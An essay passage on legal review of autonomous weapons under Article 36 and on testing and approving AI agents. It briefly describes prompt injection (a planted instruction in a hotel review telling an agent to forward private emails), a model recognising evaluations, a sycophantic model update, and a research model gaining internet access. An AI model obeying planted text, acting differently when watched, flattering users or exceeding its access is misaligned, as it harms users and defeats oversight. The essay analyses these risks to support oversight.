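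Researchers who study AI agents sometimes use "predictable" differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, call an agent predictable if its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. A person can then check the doubtful cases. But this meaning is much narrower than the lawyers', since an agent could report its confidence accurately and still do something its user never expected.

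### Why an opaque weapon may be unlawful by nature

The ICRC derives a limit on opaque weapons from the ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit. The argument has three steps:

1. To direct a weapon or limit its effects, the user has to foresee what it will do.
2. If a weapon is so opaque that the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, the user cannot foresee what it will do.
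3. Using it therefore amounts to firing blind. Because the cause lies in the design, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature.

If the argument holds, the reviewer has to refuse the weapon, because no condition on place or duration would let anyone aim it.

The ICRC focuses on two kinds of weapon. The first uses machine learning that can change how the weapon works after an attack has begun, so that it applies force in ways its user did not foresee. The second is a complex swarm, in which many machines react to one another and may produce behaviour that nobody programmed. The ICRC concludes that such weapons would "likely be indiscriminate by nature".

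The argument's second step is its weakest, because people can often predict what they cannot explain. Sailors predicted the tides long before anyone knew what caused them. The argument is strong for a weapon that keeps learning during an attack, because its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do next. It is weaker for a neural network that stays fixed after thorough testing.

The important question about a swarm is whether anyone knows the probabilities of how it will behave in the place where it will fight. The ICRC objects that a commander would have only probabilities to go on, but its own 2019 report accepts that any assessment of an autonomous system is an estimate, and ordinary artillery shells scatter too.

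*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) describes a workshop at which 27 legal experts discussed these questions. They broadly agreed that a "predictably unpredictable" weapon, such as one that attacks everything that moves, would be unlawful. They disagreed about software that keeps learning. Several thought it would make a weapon unlawful however an army used it, while a few thought it could make a weapon more reliable if the learning capability had first passed testing and review.

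The experts also disagreed about what the user has to foresee. The United States accepts some uncertainty about when and where a weapon will strike, as long as it attacks only things that match its target profile within an area set in advance. A Harpy can meet that standard. If the user also had to know the exact location of each strike, hardly any autonomous weapon would be lawful.

### Whether good test results are enough

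The case for relying on test results is that armies already judge soldiers by their training and record, though no commander can explain what goes on in a soldier's brain. If a machine misidentified fewer targets under the same conditions than the soldiers it would replace, rejecting it because nobody understands it could lead to more civilian deaths.

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, considers this comparison in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He accepts that people make mistakes, and probably make more as the pace of war increases. But other people can identify and understand a human mistake and learn from it, which may be impossible with AI. Boothby also asks, but does not answer, whether passing tests is enough when a system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons.

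Buchan thinks a good record that nobody can explain may be "more luck than judgement". But luck alone is unlikely to last for thousands of trials. The greater danger is that the system relies on something that happened to accompany the right answer in every test. Suppose all the tanks in the test pictures stood on mud and all the tractors on grass. Software that recognised mud would pass, and would then attack tractors in a muddy field. A bigger test with the same flaw would make the result look more convincing, whereas an explanation of how the software worked would reveal the problem.

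A different objection is that predictability is too vague to serve as a legal test. The academic Kate Conroy argued at a Red Cross conference that what counts as predictable enough is likely to be subjective and to vary with military objectives (Conroy 2024, *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Conroy also doubts that focusing on predictability will prevent much harm, because people carefully planned some of the most shocking recent harms to civilians, and the AI they used did exactly what they asked.

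The second point shows that predictability is not sufficient, but not that reviewers can do without it. The rules on distinction and proportionality forbid some attacks that go exactly as planned, and a commander who cannot predict how an attack will go will struggle to apply those rules. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer because, as Bruun and colleagues note, humanitarian law does not set a maximum failure rate or any other explicit standard of predictability.

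Boothby expects states to fill this gap by treating trust as a matter of degree. They would set a threshold for each kind of system, based on its purpose and the consequences of failure, and testers would measure whether a system reached it. This would give reviewers a definite standard, but only if testing can show that a system meets it.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose a system fails at random with probability p in each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record this long would occur only 5% of the time:

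(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to exp(−pn). Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 actions at that rate |
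|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The last column matters for agents that take many steps, because even low failure rates add up. An agent that makes a mistake in 1 of every 1,000 actions and takes 100 actions a night would make at least one mistake about every tenth night.

A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be far lower. The test is also hard to pass. A system that fails on average once in 2,000 trials fails half as often as a standard of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

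Few armies could afford 3,000 live launches of a weapon that destroys itself when it hits, so testers rely partly on computer simulations. The ICRC warns that these generally cannot reproduce the real world, and that their designers would need to know every critical situation in advance. AI agents are much cheaper to test, since a company can run thousands of copies overnight on an imitation of a hotel website. But the trials have to be independent, because booking the same room 3,000 times shows little about how the agent would handle other hotels.

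Even when trials are easy to run, they are not enough to show that a failure is very rare. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Proving this only through trials without a failure would take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. The regulator also requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, which makes its behaviour easier to analyse in advance.

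Knowing how a system works can therefore replace tests that are impossible to run. This is a practical reason to want understandable systems, whatever one thinks of the ICRC's legal argument. The reviewer of an opaque system must rely mostly on trials, which can support only fairly modest claims.

### When real use differs from the test

The 3/n bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose a weapon passes all 3,000 trials in dry weather but fails 5% of the time in rain. If it rains during a tenth of its missions, 1 mission in 200 will fail in rain. That is five times the 0.1% bound that the tests seemed to establish, and the reviewer could not have predicted it from the test results.

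According to the ICRC, testers cannot try every possible input to an autonomous system, or even know what share of its possible outputs they have tested. Developers of self-driving cars face the same difficulty with rare situations, which may take millions or billions of kilometres of driving to find. War makes testing harder still because conditions change as it goes on. Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a change of uniforms could confuse software that had learned to recognise soldiers by the old ones.

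Approving the weapon only for dry weather would reduce the risk from rain, but a condition of use cannot protect against differences that nobody has thought of.

A difference of a few words between testing and use can affect how well an AI agent performs. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately caused errors in the tools that agents were using, and changed details such as the format of dates. Most agents coped well with these changes, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A company that tests an agent with one carefully written request should therefore expect more failures once hundreds of employees make the same request in their own words.

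### Decoys and planted instructions

An adversary weakens the evidence further, because failures are then no longer random. If a sensor misreads one object in a million, ordinary testing will probably never reveal the error, but an enemy who discovers which object it is can build a hundred copies. The ICRC cites research in which small stickers made image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Most people on a road aren't trying to fool the software, but an enemy in a war will be trying all the time. Attackers can also use such tricks to harm civilians. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that a weapon takes it for a military vehicle.

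The counterpart for AI agents is prompt injection, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as a malicious person instructing an agent to carry out an unauthorised task. The instruction can be in a web page, an email or a document that the agent reads.

Decoys and planted instructions both work because the machine acts on material that other people can alter. The main difference is that a decoy changes only what a weapon detects, while planted text can change an agent's task. A fake radar may lure a Harpy to the wrong place, but the Harpy will still dive only at signals that match its library. An agent comparing hotels, however, might read a review containing an instruction to forward the family's private emails.

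The possible harm therefore depends on everything the agent can reach, not just on the task its user set. If the agent has no access to the family's email, it can't forward their messages even if planted text fools it, and separate databases limit harm in the same way.

It is also well worth hiring people to try to deceive the system, but the 3/n bound does not apply to the results. Even if 3,000 attempts fail, the next attacker may think of something that none of the testers tried. Ordinary reliability studies provide even less evidence about this danger, and Rabanser and colleagues explicitly excluded deliberate attacks from theirs.

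### How consistent current models and agents are

In late 2026, the best AI models rarely get simple questions wrong, but they do so more often than a single score suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

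If mistakes were purely random, the fall would have been much larger. A model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The models' mistakes must therefore cluster on certain questions, and 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models involved visual perception. This clustering helps a reviewer, who can keep a system away from tasks it is known to do badly.

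These figures probably overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions correctly. The exam consists of single questions, so it does not measure how mistakes accumulate when an agent takes many steps.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents directly. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task, using 26 customer-service tasks for an airline and 165 tasks for a general assistant. They measured consistency for each task with the formula

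(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. The average was low for all the models. Accuracy had risen considerably over the two years, but reliability had improved much less, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

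A newer paper, *cua-speedrun* (2026), reports more encouraging results from five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks. The model fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. Rabanser and colleagues' formula gives this a consistency score of about 0.97. The tasks differed from those in the earlier tests, so the results do not prove that newer agents are more consistent in general, but they show that an agent can be very consistent on some kinds of work.

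Repeated runs are also no substitute for varied tasks. Nearly every task had the same result each time, so the 250 runs gave little more information about how the agent would do on a new task than 50 runs would have. Five runs of one task without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 45% on that task.

A stable average can also hide changes in what an agent gets right. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller model, passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 48 tasks had a different result the second time. A company that relied on the agent for one of those 48 tasks could not have seen from the average that its result was inconsistent.

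Small differences between averages take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of 500 programming tasks in which detecting an improvement of two percentage points took about 9 runs of the whole set, and detecting an improvement of one point took about 36.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with more autonomy should have to be more consistent. An agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten may still be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends fixing the minimum acceptable results before testing begins. Otherwise, a company that wants to use the agent could see the results and set the minimum just below them. The paper also recommends reporting each measure separately, because in a single combined score, a high success rate could offset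 occasional attempts to do something forbidden.

### When a system can tell that it is being tested

In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document that sets out the model's test results, reported signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. A model that can do this may behave differently in tests than in real use, in which case its results would describe only its behaviour in tests. More trials would not solve this problem if the model could recognise them too.

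A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Testers can check whether it does by making some tests look more like real use and comparing the results. But they cannot be sure that the model has missed any remaining differences, particularly if they do not understand how it works.

A better check is to give the agent a company's real tasks for a few weeks, but hold back every payment and message until a person has looked at it. The agent's behaviour might still change once it had permission to act alone, so someone would have to keep checking a sample of its actions. Armies have fewer chances to run this kind of test, because in peacetime they have no enemy to use a weapon against.

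## When a change requires a new review

Test results describe a system as it was when tested. Weapons can stay in service for decades while engineers keep altering them, and the software behind an AI agent may change several times a year. Nobody could keep such a system in use if every change cancelled its approval, but an approval that remained valid through every change could end up covering a system that no reviewer has examined.

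### When a modified weapon counts as new

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not define the word. Buchan argues that a modified weapon counts as new when the change is material, which someone has to judge case by case. For example, software that defends a state's own computer networks needs another review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into their networks. A drone does not need one just because its maker has reduced its size and weight to save fuel.

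Some official guidance sets a lower threshold. The ICRC's 2006 guide calls for reviewing any weapon that has passed a review and "is subsequently modified", without specifying how large the modification must be. The British procedure provides for another review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. US Army rules are closer to Buchan's test. Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that soldiers invalidate a weapon's legal opinion if they substantially change its intended use or expected effects.

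The rival position is that lawyers should review an autonomous weapon throughout its life. Buchan attributes this position to Australia's 2024 guide and to the scholars Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja write that military AI needs regular changes to stay safe and effective, so buying it can be more like buying a service than goods. They warn that being overly legalistic about whether a review is required could make reviews less useful.

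The wording of Article 36 favours Buchan, because the stages it lists (study, development, acquisition and adoption) all come before a weapon enters service. Supporters of lifelong review can point to the United Nations expert group's conclusion, reported in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), that states must ensure compliance throughout a weapon's life cycle. But a state could do that by monitoring and restricting a weapon, without repeating the full review. Lifelong review would also be a heavy demand on governments that do not yet review weapons. Buchan quotes a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, although more than 170 have joined Additional Protocol I.

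The two positions are closer in practice than in theory. The Australian Department of Defence was already using a material-change test in 2020, when it required reviews of "new or materially modified" weapons. Its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) tells staff to ask lawyers early whether an AI weapon needs a review, and at which stages of its life. Lawyers can therefore stay involved throughout but carry out full reviews only at certain points. Buchan's test also needs some monitoring, because someone has to notice a material change before it can trigger a review.

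### A lighter airframe and a new target profile

Even a lighter airframe can matter when the targeting software stays the same. Suppose the fuel it saves lets a loitering munition search for nine hours instead of six. In the model of outdated decisions described earlier, the chance that the launch decision no longer holds by the end of the mission rises from 11% to 16% in a slow-changing place, and from 70% to 83% in a fast-changing one.

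Whether the weapon's extra endurance is a material change depends on the original approval. If the reviewer limited every mission to six hours, the extra endurance makes no difference until someone asks to lift the limit. If the reviewer assumed that the weapon would run out of fuel after six hours, the approval needs another review.

Adding a new class of target, such as lorries for a weapon approved only for use against tanks, requires a new review on either view. The decision is harder when the class stays the same but the target profile changes. In McKee and Colclough's scenario, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that sensors no longer recognise them. Engineers respond with a software update, which troops may need within hours.

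The updated weapon is still meant to attack only tanks, but it will now strike some objects it would previously have ignored, perhaps including a civilian lorry loaded with tyres. Suppose the update restores the detection rate to 95% but raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. Among 10 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, the share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles rises from 10% to 17%. Testing the update only on tanks would not reveal this increase.

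One of McKee and Colclough's proposals is for central lawyers to review the basic system and legal staff in the war zone to review modifications. These staff could respond faster and would know more about local traffic. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field would always have the technical knowledge to review AI, or access to the experts who do. Central lawyers could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand which tests an update must pass.

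A weapon can also become more dangerous without being modified. Moving the sensor in the earlier example from the desert to crowded roads matters far more than many software updates, so the British procedure sensibly covers changes in use as well as capability.

### Software that keeps learning in the field

If a weapon learns during service, it may change without any engineer deciding to change it, so there may be no obvious moment to ask for a new legal review. Copies may also learn different things, so weapons that were identical when an army bought them could come to differ slightly. Some lawyers think such learning makes a weapon unlawful regardless. For a state that allows it, Buchan's test is hard to apply because a material change may build up from thousands of tiny ones.

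Regularly reviewing a weapon while it is in service would not fully solve the problem. A review is supposed to come before use, but the weapon may strike something because of what it has learned before lawyers can examine the change. Each review would therefore have to cover everything the weapon could learn before the next one, which is possible only if engineers limit what it can learn.

Engineers might let a radar-hunting munition learn a better angle of attack but prevent it from lowering the standard for a match with its signal library. A better angle helps it do the approved task, while a lower standard would add targets nobody had approved. If engineers cannot allow one change while preventing the other, they can collect data from the weapons in service, retrain the software at a base, and test it before installing it. The software then improves more slowly, but lawyers have a fixed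 version to review.

Australia convened expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and 2024. In the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski report that the first meeting produced 30 "elements of possible good practice", a list they call "still nascent". One of the key challenges identified at that meeting was working out which modifications of an autonomous weapon require another review.

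*Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that one theme of the second meeting, which brought together experts from eight states, was the difference between legal review as a process and as an outcome. The dispute over learning weapons depends partly on this difference, because a process can continue for as long as the weapon keeps learning, but the outcome is a dated opinion that learning can make obsolete.

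After another symposium in May 2025, McKee and Colclough were still urging the US Army to consider when retraining an approved weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

### When the law changes and the weapon does not

Buchan holds that a state must carry out a new review when its legal obligations change. This stretches the word "new", because the weapon may be unchanged. But the original reviewer compared the weapon with one set of rules, and the answer may differ under another. A state that had approved anti-personnel mines, for example, could not rely on that approval after joining the 1997 treaty that bans them.

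The same could happen with autonomous weapons. If states agreed to the ICRC's proposal to limit these weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, every state that joined the treaty would have to check the target profiles already in service. This would be much easier if the original reviews listed the rules and assumptions behind each approval.

### What can change in an AI agent

An AI agent has more parts that can change than a typical munition does, and some of them belong to other companies. For each change, whoever approved the agent needs to know whether it adds delegated decisions, which no person checks first, or changes how the agent makes the existing ones.

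| What changes | Example | Effect on delegated decisions | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The underlying model | The supplier releases a new version | The agent has the same permissions but may use them differently | Repeat the original tests |
| The instructions | "Find the cheapest room" becomes "find the best room" | The agent may accept risks it used to avoid | Test the new wording |
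| The tools and accounts | The agent gets a bank card | The agent can make a new kind of decision | Carry out a new review |
| The memory | The agent notes that the family once accepted a non-refundable room | The agent may stop asking first | Keep permissions out of its memory |
| The users | A second department starts using the agent | The agent receives tasks that nobody tested | Compare the new tasks with the approved ones |

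A new tool can require a new review even if it only lets the agent read. An agent that gains access to incoming email may not be able to do anything new, but strangers can now plant instructions in what it reads. If the agent already has a bank card, email access may be a more serious change than a higher card limit. A faster computer or a new screen layout normally doesn't change the agent's decisions.

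Tests can miss a change in a model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that its standard evaluations had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. ChatGPT was mostly answering questions rather than acting as an agent, but an agent that agrees too readily could approve a doubtful refund.

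The product kept the same name, so a company that built on such a model might not have noticed the update. Suppliers often let developers choose a fixed version, which gives a company time to test the next one. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the company has to plan for changes it did not ask for.

An AI agent's memory is the closest counterpart to a weapon that learns in the field, because it can change after every task and develops differently for each user. The remedy is similar too. The agent may remember that a family likes quiet rooms, but the rule that it must ask before making a non-refundable booking should be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

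An approval lasts longer if it relies on limits that other software enforces. If the bank refuses any payment above €200, a new model cannot make a larger one, though it might still choose a bad hotel. If the approval relied entirely on the old model's good judgement, the family could conclude very little from it about the new model.

Companies should compare each version of an agent with both the previous version and the one they originally approved. Ten updates that each make an agent slightly less likely to ask for permission could add up to a large change in its behavior.

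### Approving a range of changes in advance

Since December 2022, American law has let makers of medical devices seek approval for significant software updates in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without applying again for each one, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

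The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but it recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- Description of modifications: the specific changes that the maker intends to make, and how they should affect the device's performance.
- Modification protocol: how the maker will manage data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results that it must achieve.
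- Impact assessment: the benefits and risks of each change, the combined effect of all the changes, and how the protocol will control the risks.

Suppose a program looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow the maker to retrain it for a new type of scanner, as long as the new version finds at least as many strokes without raising more false alarms. If the new version fails the test, the maker should record the failure and not release that version. The plan could not allow the maker to turn the program into a tumour detector, because that would be a different use.

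A weapons reviewer could do the same for the tanks with tyres, approving retraining on new disguises if each update passes a test that includes local civilian vehicles. However, an army at war has less time than a medical company and less reliable data. A company with an AI agent could also use this approach, allowing the agent to move to a newer model after repeating the original tests but requiring a full review before it gets another account. In either case, the plan has to be specific, because permission for "any improvement" would amount to approving versions that nobody can describe yet.

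The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

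Both laws therefore give companies a reason to plan changes in advance. The FDA examines a maker's plan before authorising it, whereas the AI Act lets many providers assess their own systems. Providers that want to avoid repeated assessments have an incentive to describe their planned changes broadly.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products such as machinery. In 2026, European lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Buchan's rule for weapons is stricter, because a new legal obligation requires a state to review even unaltered weapons.

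## Who grants approval and who answers for the result

Rules about when to repeat a review protect nobody in a country that never carries out the first one. The 2019 estimate, which Buchan still relied on in 2026, was that fewer than 20 states were known to carry out reviews, compared with more than 170 treaty members. By 2006, nine states had told the ICRC that they had a review procedure, so the number had at most roughly doubled by 2019.

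The United States and Israel conduct reviews but have not joined the treaty, so the share of treaty members that comply is lower than these numbers suggest. If the estimate includes those two countries, at most about one member in ten was openly conducting the reviews that Article 36 requires.

Some states may review their weapons without telling anyone. The known reviewers also include large arms producers, so the share of new designs that lawyers examine is probably larger than the share of countries known to conduct reviews. But a member state that imports all its drones and has no reviewer still breaches Article 36 each time it buys a new model.

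Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the treaty have the same duty under customary law. The argument that they do is that more than 170 states have accepted the duty and that an 1868 declaration on explosive bullets contained an early version of it. Buchan sees two problems with this argument. Few of those states seem to conduct the reviews they promised, and neither of the two states outside the treaty known to conduct reviews treats them as a customary obligation. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to make sure it uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them compulsory.

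Buchan finds a firmer basis in the duty to "respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law, which binds every state. A state can hardly respect the law if it never checks whether a new weapon complies. But this supports a narrower duty than Article 36 imposes. A state would have to check a weapon only before fielding it, not from the study stage, and only against humanitarian law.

### Why the results stay secret

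States judge their own weapons, mostly in secret, and no outside body can overturn the result. According to a commentary quoted by the ICRC, members of the Protocol can ask one another about their review procedures. This does not entitle them to see what a reviewer concluded about a particular weapon.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A full review of the Harpy would describe the signals the weapon recognises and the conditions in which it makes mistakes, and an enemy would need that information to hide a radar or build a decoy. Manufacturers also want to protect their designs. In September 2026, Turkey told the United Nations expert group that nothing in its report should require anyone to share source code or training data, according to the meeting transcript.

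When states keep weapons reviews secret, outsiders cannot tell a rigorous review from a perfunctory one. Buchan writes that secrecy causes reviews to vary in intensity and raises doubts about whether some states conduct them at all.

Governments have tried to reduce these doubts by sharing their methods but not their results. The UK government (2016) reported that fourteen states compared procedures at a forum in 2015, and that academics, procurement staff and industry representatives joined some sessions. France has recommended that states exchange procedures and agree on best practices. The compendium by Boulanin and Verbruggen and the March 2025 meeting described in *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* served the same purpose.

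Sharing methods helps states that want to do better, especially those starting from nothing, but it does little when a state describes an excellent procedure and doesn't follow it.

Governments could publish some information about review results without helping an enemy. In *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper for the British campaign group Article 36, Minor (2016) drew on other kinds of regulation to suggest publishing certain results or processes, giving independent bodies a role in enforcement, and making a politician clearly accountable for the outcome. A government could, for example, publish how many weapons it reviewed each year, how many it approved with conditions and how many it refused. If the figures showed that it had approved every weapon for 20 years, it would face pressure to explain why.

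### Whether national reviews are enough

The ICRC recommends reviews but says they do not replace shared limits on autonomous weapons. Some governments prefer to rely on national reviews and good practice. The two sides disagree mainly about whether existing law is adequate. A reviewer can apply only existing rules, so if none of them forbids a kind of weapon that most people would find unacceptable, an honest and competent reviewer may have to approve it.

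Minor gives several reasons for wanting international rules. States may read the existing law narrowly and reach inconsistent results. Few of them conduct reviews, and building the capacity worldwide would take a long time. Minor also argues that autonomous weapons change how much control people have over force in general, while a reviewer looks at one weapon at a time. A military lawyer reviewing a particular drone is poorly placed to decide whether machines should select people as targets at all.

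Supporters of national reviews can point out that a state can improve its own procedure without waiting for its rivals to agree, and that a treaty binds only the states that join it. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) reported that several governments that year supported exchanging review procedures and developing common standards from them. In 2022, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a joint set of good practices.

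A year after Minor's paper, the same group suggested combining the two approaches. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposed a treaty obligation to keep meaningful human control over weapons. National reviewers would apply this obligation to each new system, asking, for example, whether a commander can know enough about where and when force will occur, and whether anyone can deactivate the weapon after launch.

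Combining a treaty with weapons reviews is more convincing than either approach alone, because a treaty needs someone to apply it to actual machines and reviewers need a rule to apply. But states would still be reviewing their own weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". If a treaty used such a phrase, each state's own lawyers would decide, probably in secret, what was appropriate for a weapon their government wanted to buy.

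### What states decided in 2026

The December draft listed legal reviews among the things states "should" do. In the report the group adopted in September 2026, the paragraph on reviews used "must". But Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that the word only reflected each state's existing obligations. On that reading, the report did not create a duty to review for any state that lacked one.

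The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may still affect what existing reviewers have to examine. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together", while earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. The chair considered the two phrases equivalent, but Sari disagrees in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026). A missile battery may receive data from a military weather station but can fire without it, so under the older wording the station was not part of the weapon. In a network where any of several sensors might supply a target, the new wording could make each sensor a component just because it could contribute. Each might then need a review under Article 36, and Sari thinks it is unclear whether governments intended this.

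When a sensor, software and a missile are combined for a few minutes during a battle, it is also unclear who would review the combination. Separate offices may have approved each part without anyone judging them together.

The September report was weaker than many states had wanted. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

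The weapons convention's 128 members were to make the next decision at a five-day conference in Geneva in November. Many wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governed these weapons.

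*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at around two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three.

The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the group has drafted it. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC did not share that view.

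Drafting a text is some progress after more than ten years of talks, but any member can still block it at the end. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The states that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 did this by negotiating their treaty outside this convention, but it binds only its members, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined. For at least the next two years, national reviews will remain the main legal check on a new autonomous weapon before it enters service.

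### Who answers when an approved weapon does harm

Few governments dispute the principle in the expert group's December draft that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Deciding which people are responsible is harder. Suppose a state approves the Harpy, a commander sends one to search an approved area, and it dives at an enemy radar next to a hospital and kills patients.

The state is the easiest to hold responsible in principle. Under Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier was guilty, but there must have been a violation. If the commander took every feasible precaution and had no reason to expect a hospital there, the attack may have been lawful, and the state may owe the families nothing.

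The commander's criminal responsibility depends largely on what they knew. Under the Protocol, launching an indiscriminate attack is a war crime if the person knows it will cause excessive civilian harm. Carelessness is generally not enough for criminal liability, though it may end the commander's career. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but that rule is hard to apply to the Harpy because a weapon cannot commit a crime.

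The reviewer faces the least legal risk of the three. Article 36 places the duty on the state, so a poor review may put the state in breach without making the lawyer who wrote it personally liable. The reviewer could conceivably face criminal charges for knowingly helping to put an unlawful weapon into use, but not for overlooking a weakness in the test data.

An approval does not make a particular attack lawful, and a state cannot excuse a violation by pointing to its own favourable review. The approval matters more for the commander, because following every condition is some evidence of good faith. A commander who sent the weapon outside its approved area has lost that defence.

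The developers, testers and reviewers know most about how the machine fails, but the law puts most of the personal risk on the commander, who may know little about it. If everyone does their job slightly badly, patients may die without anyone being guilty of a crime. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed their rules, and the faults lay largely in the rules and criteria that other people had set.

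Article 36 would have reviewers check before approval that the procedures allow for command responsibility, and that someone is also accountable for the technical performance of the system and its parts. The December draft similarly included understandable controls, training on the weapon's limits, and internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. Investigations would help future reviewers even where nobody had committed a crime, as would the incident register proposed in the US Senate, although the state would still be investigating itself.

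### How AI developers approve their own models

AI companies also judge their own products, deciding whether a model is fit for release before an agent built on it reaches users.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case, the developer must explain why the evidence supports release, not just list the tests the system passed, because those tests may have missed something important.

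It makes sense to review a model before staff use it, because an agent with access to a company's computers can cause harm long before any customer sees it. Article 36 reviews start at the study stage for the same reason. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company can evidently stop its own work, but it also decided what counted as a reason to stop and when it was safe to resume.

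AI developers publish far more than armies do. A system card may include embarrassing results, such as signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could detect when it was being evaluated. The company still chooses most of the tests and writes the card, but outsiders can at least criticise the reasoning and try to repeat some of the tests on the released model. People outside government cannot do either with a classified weapons review.

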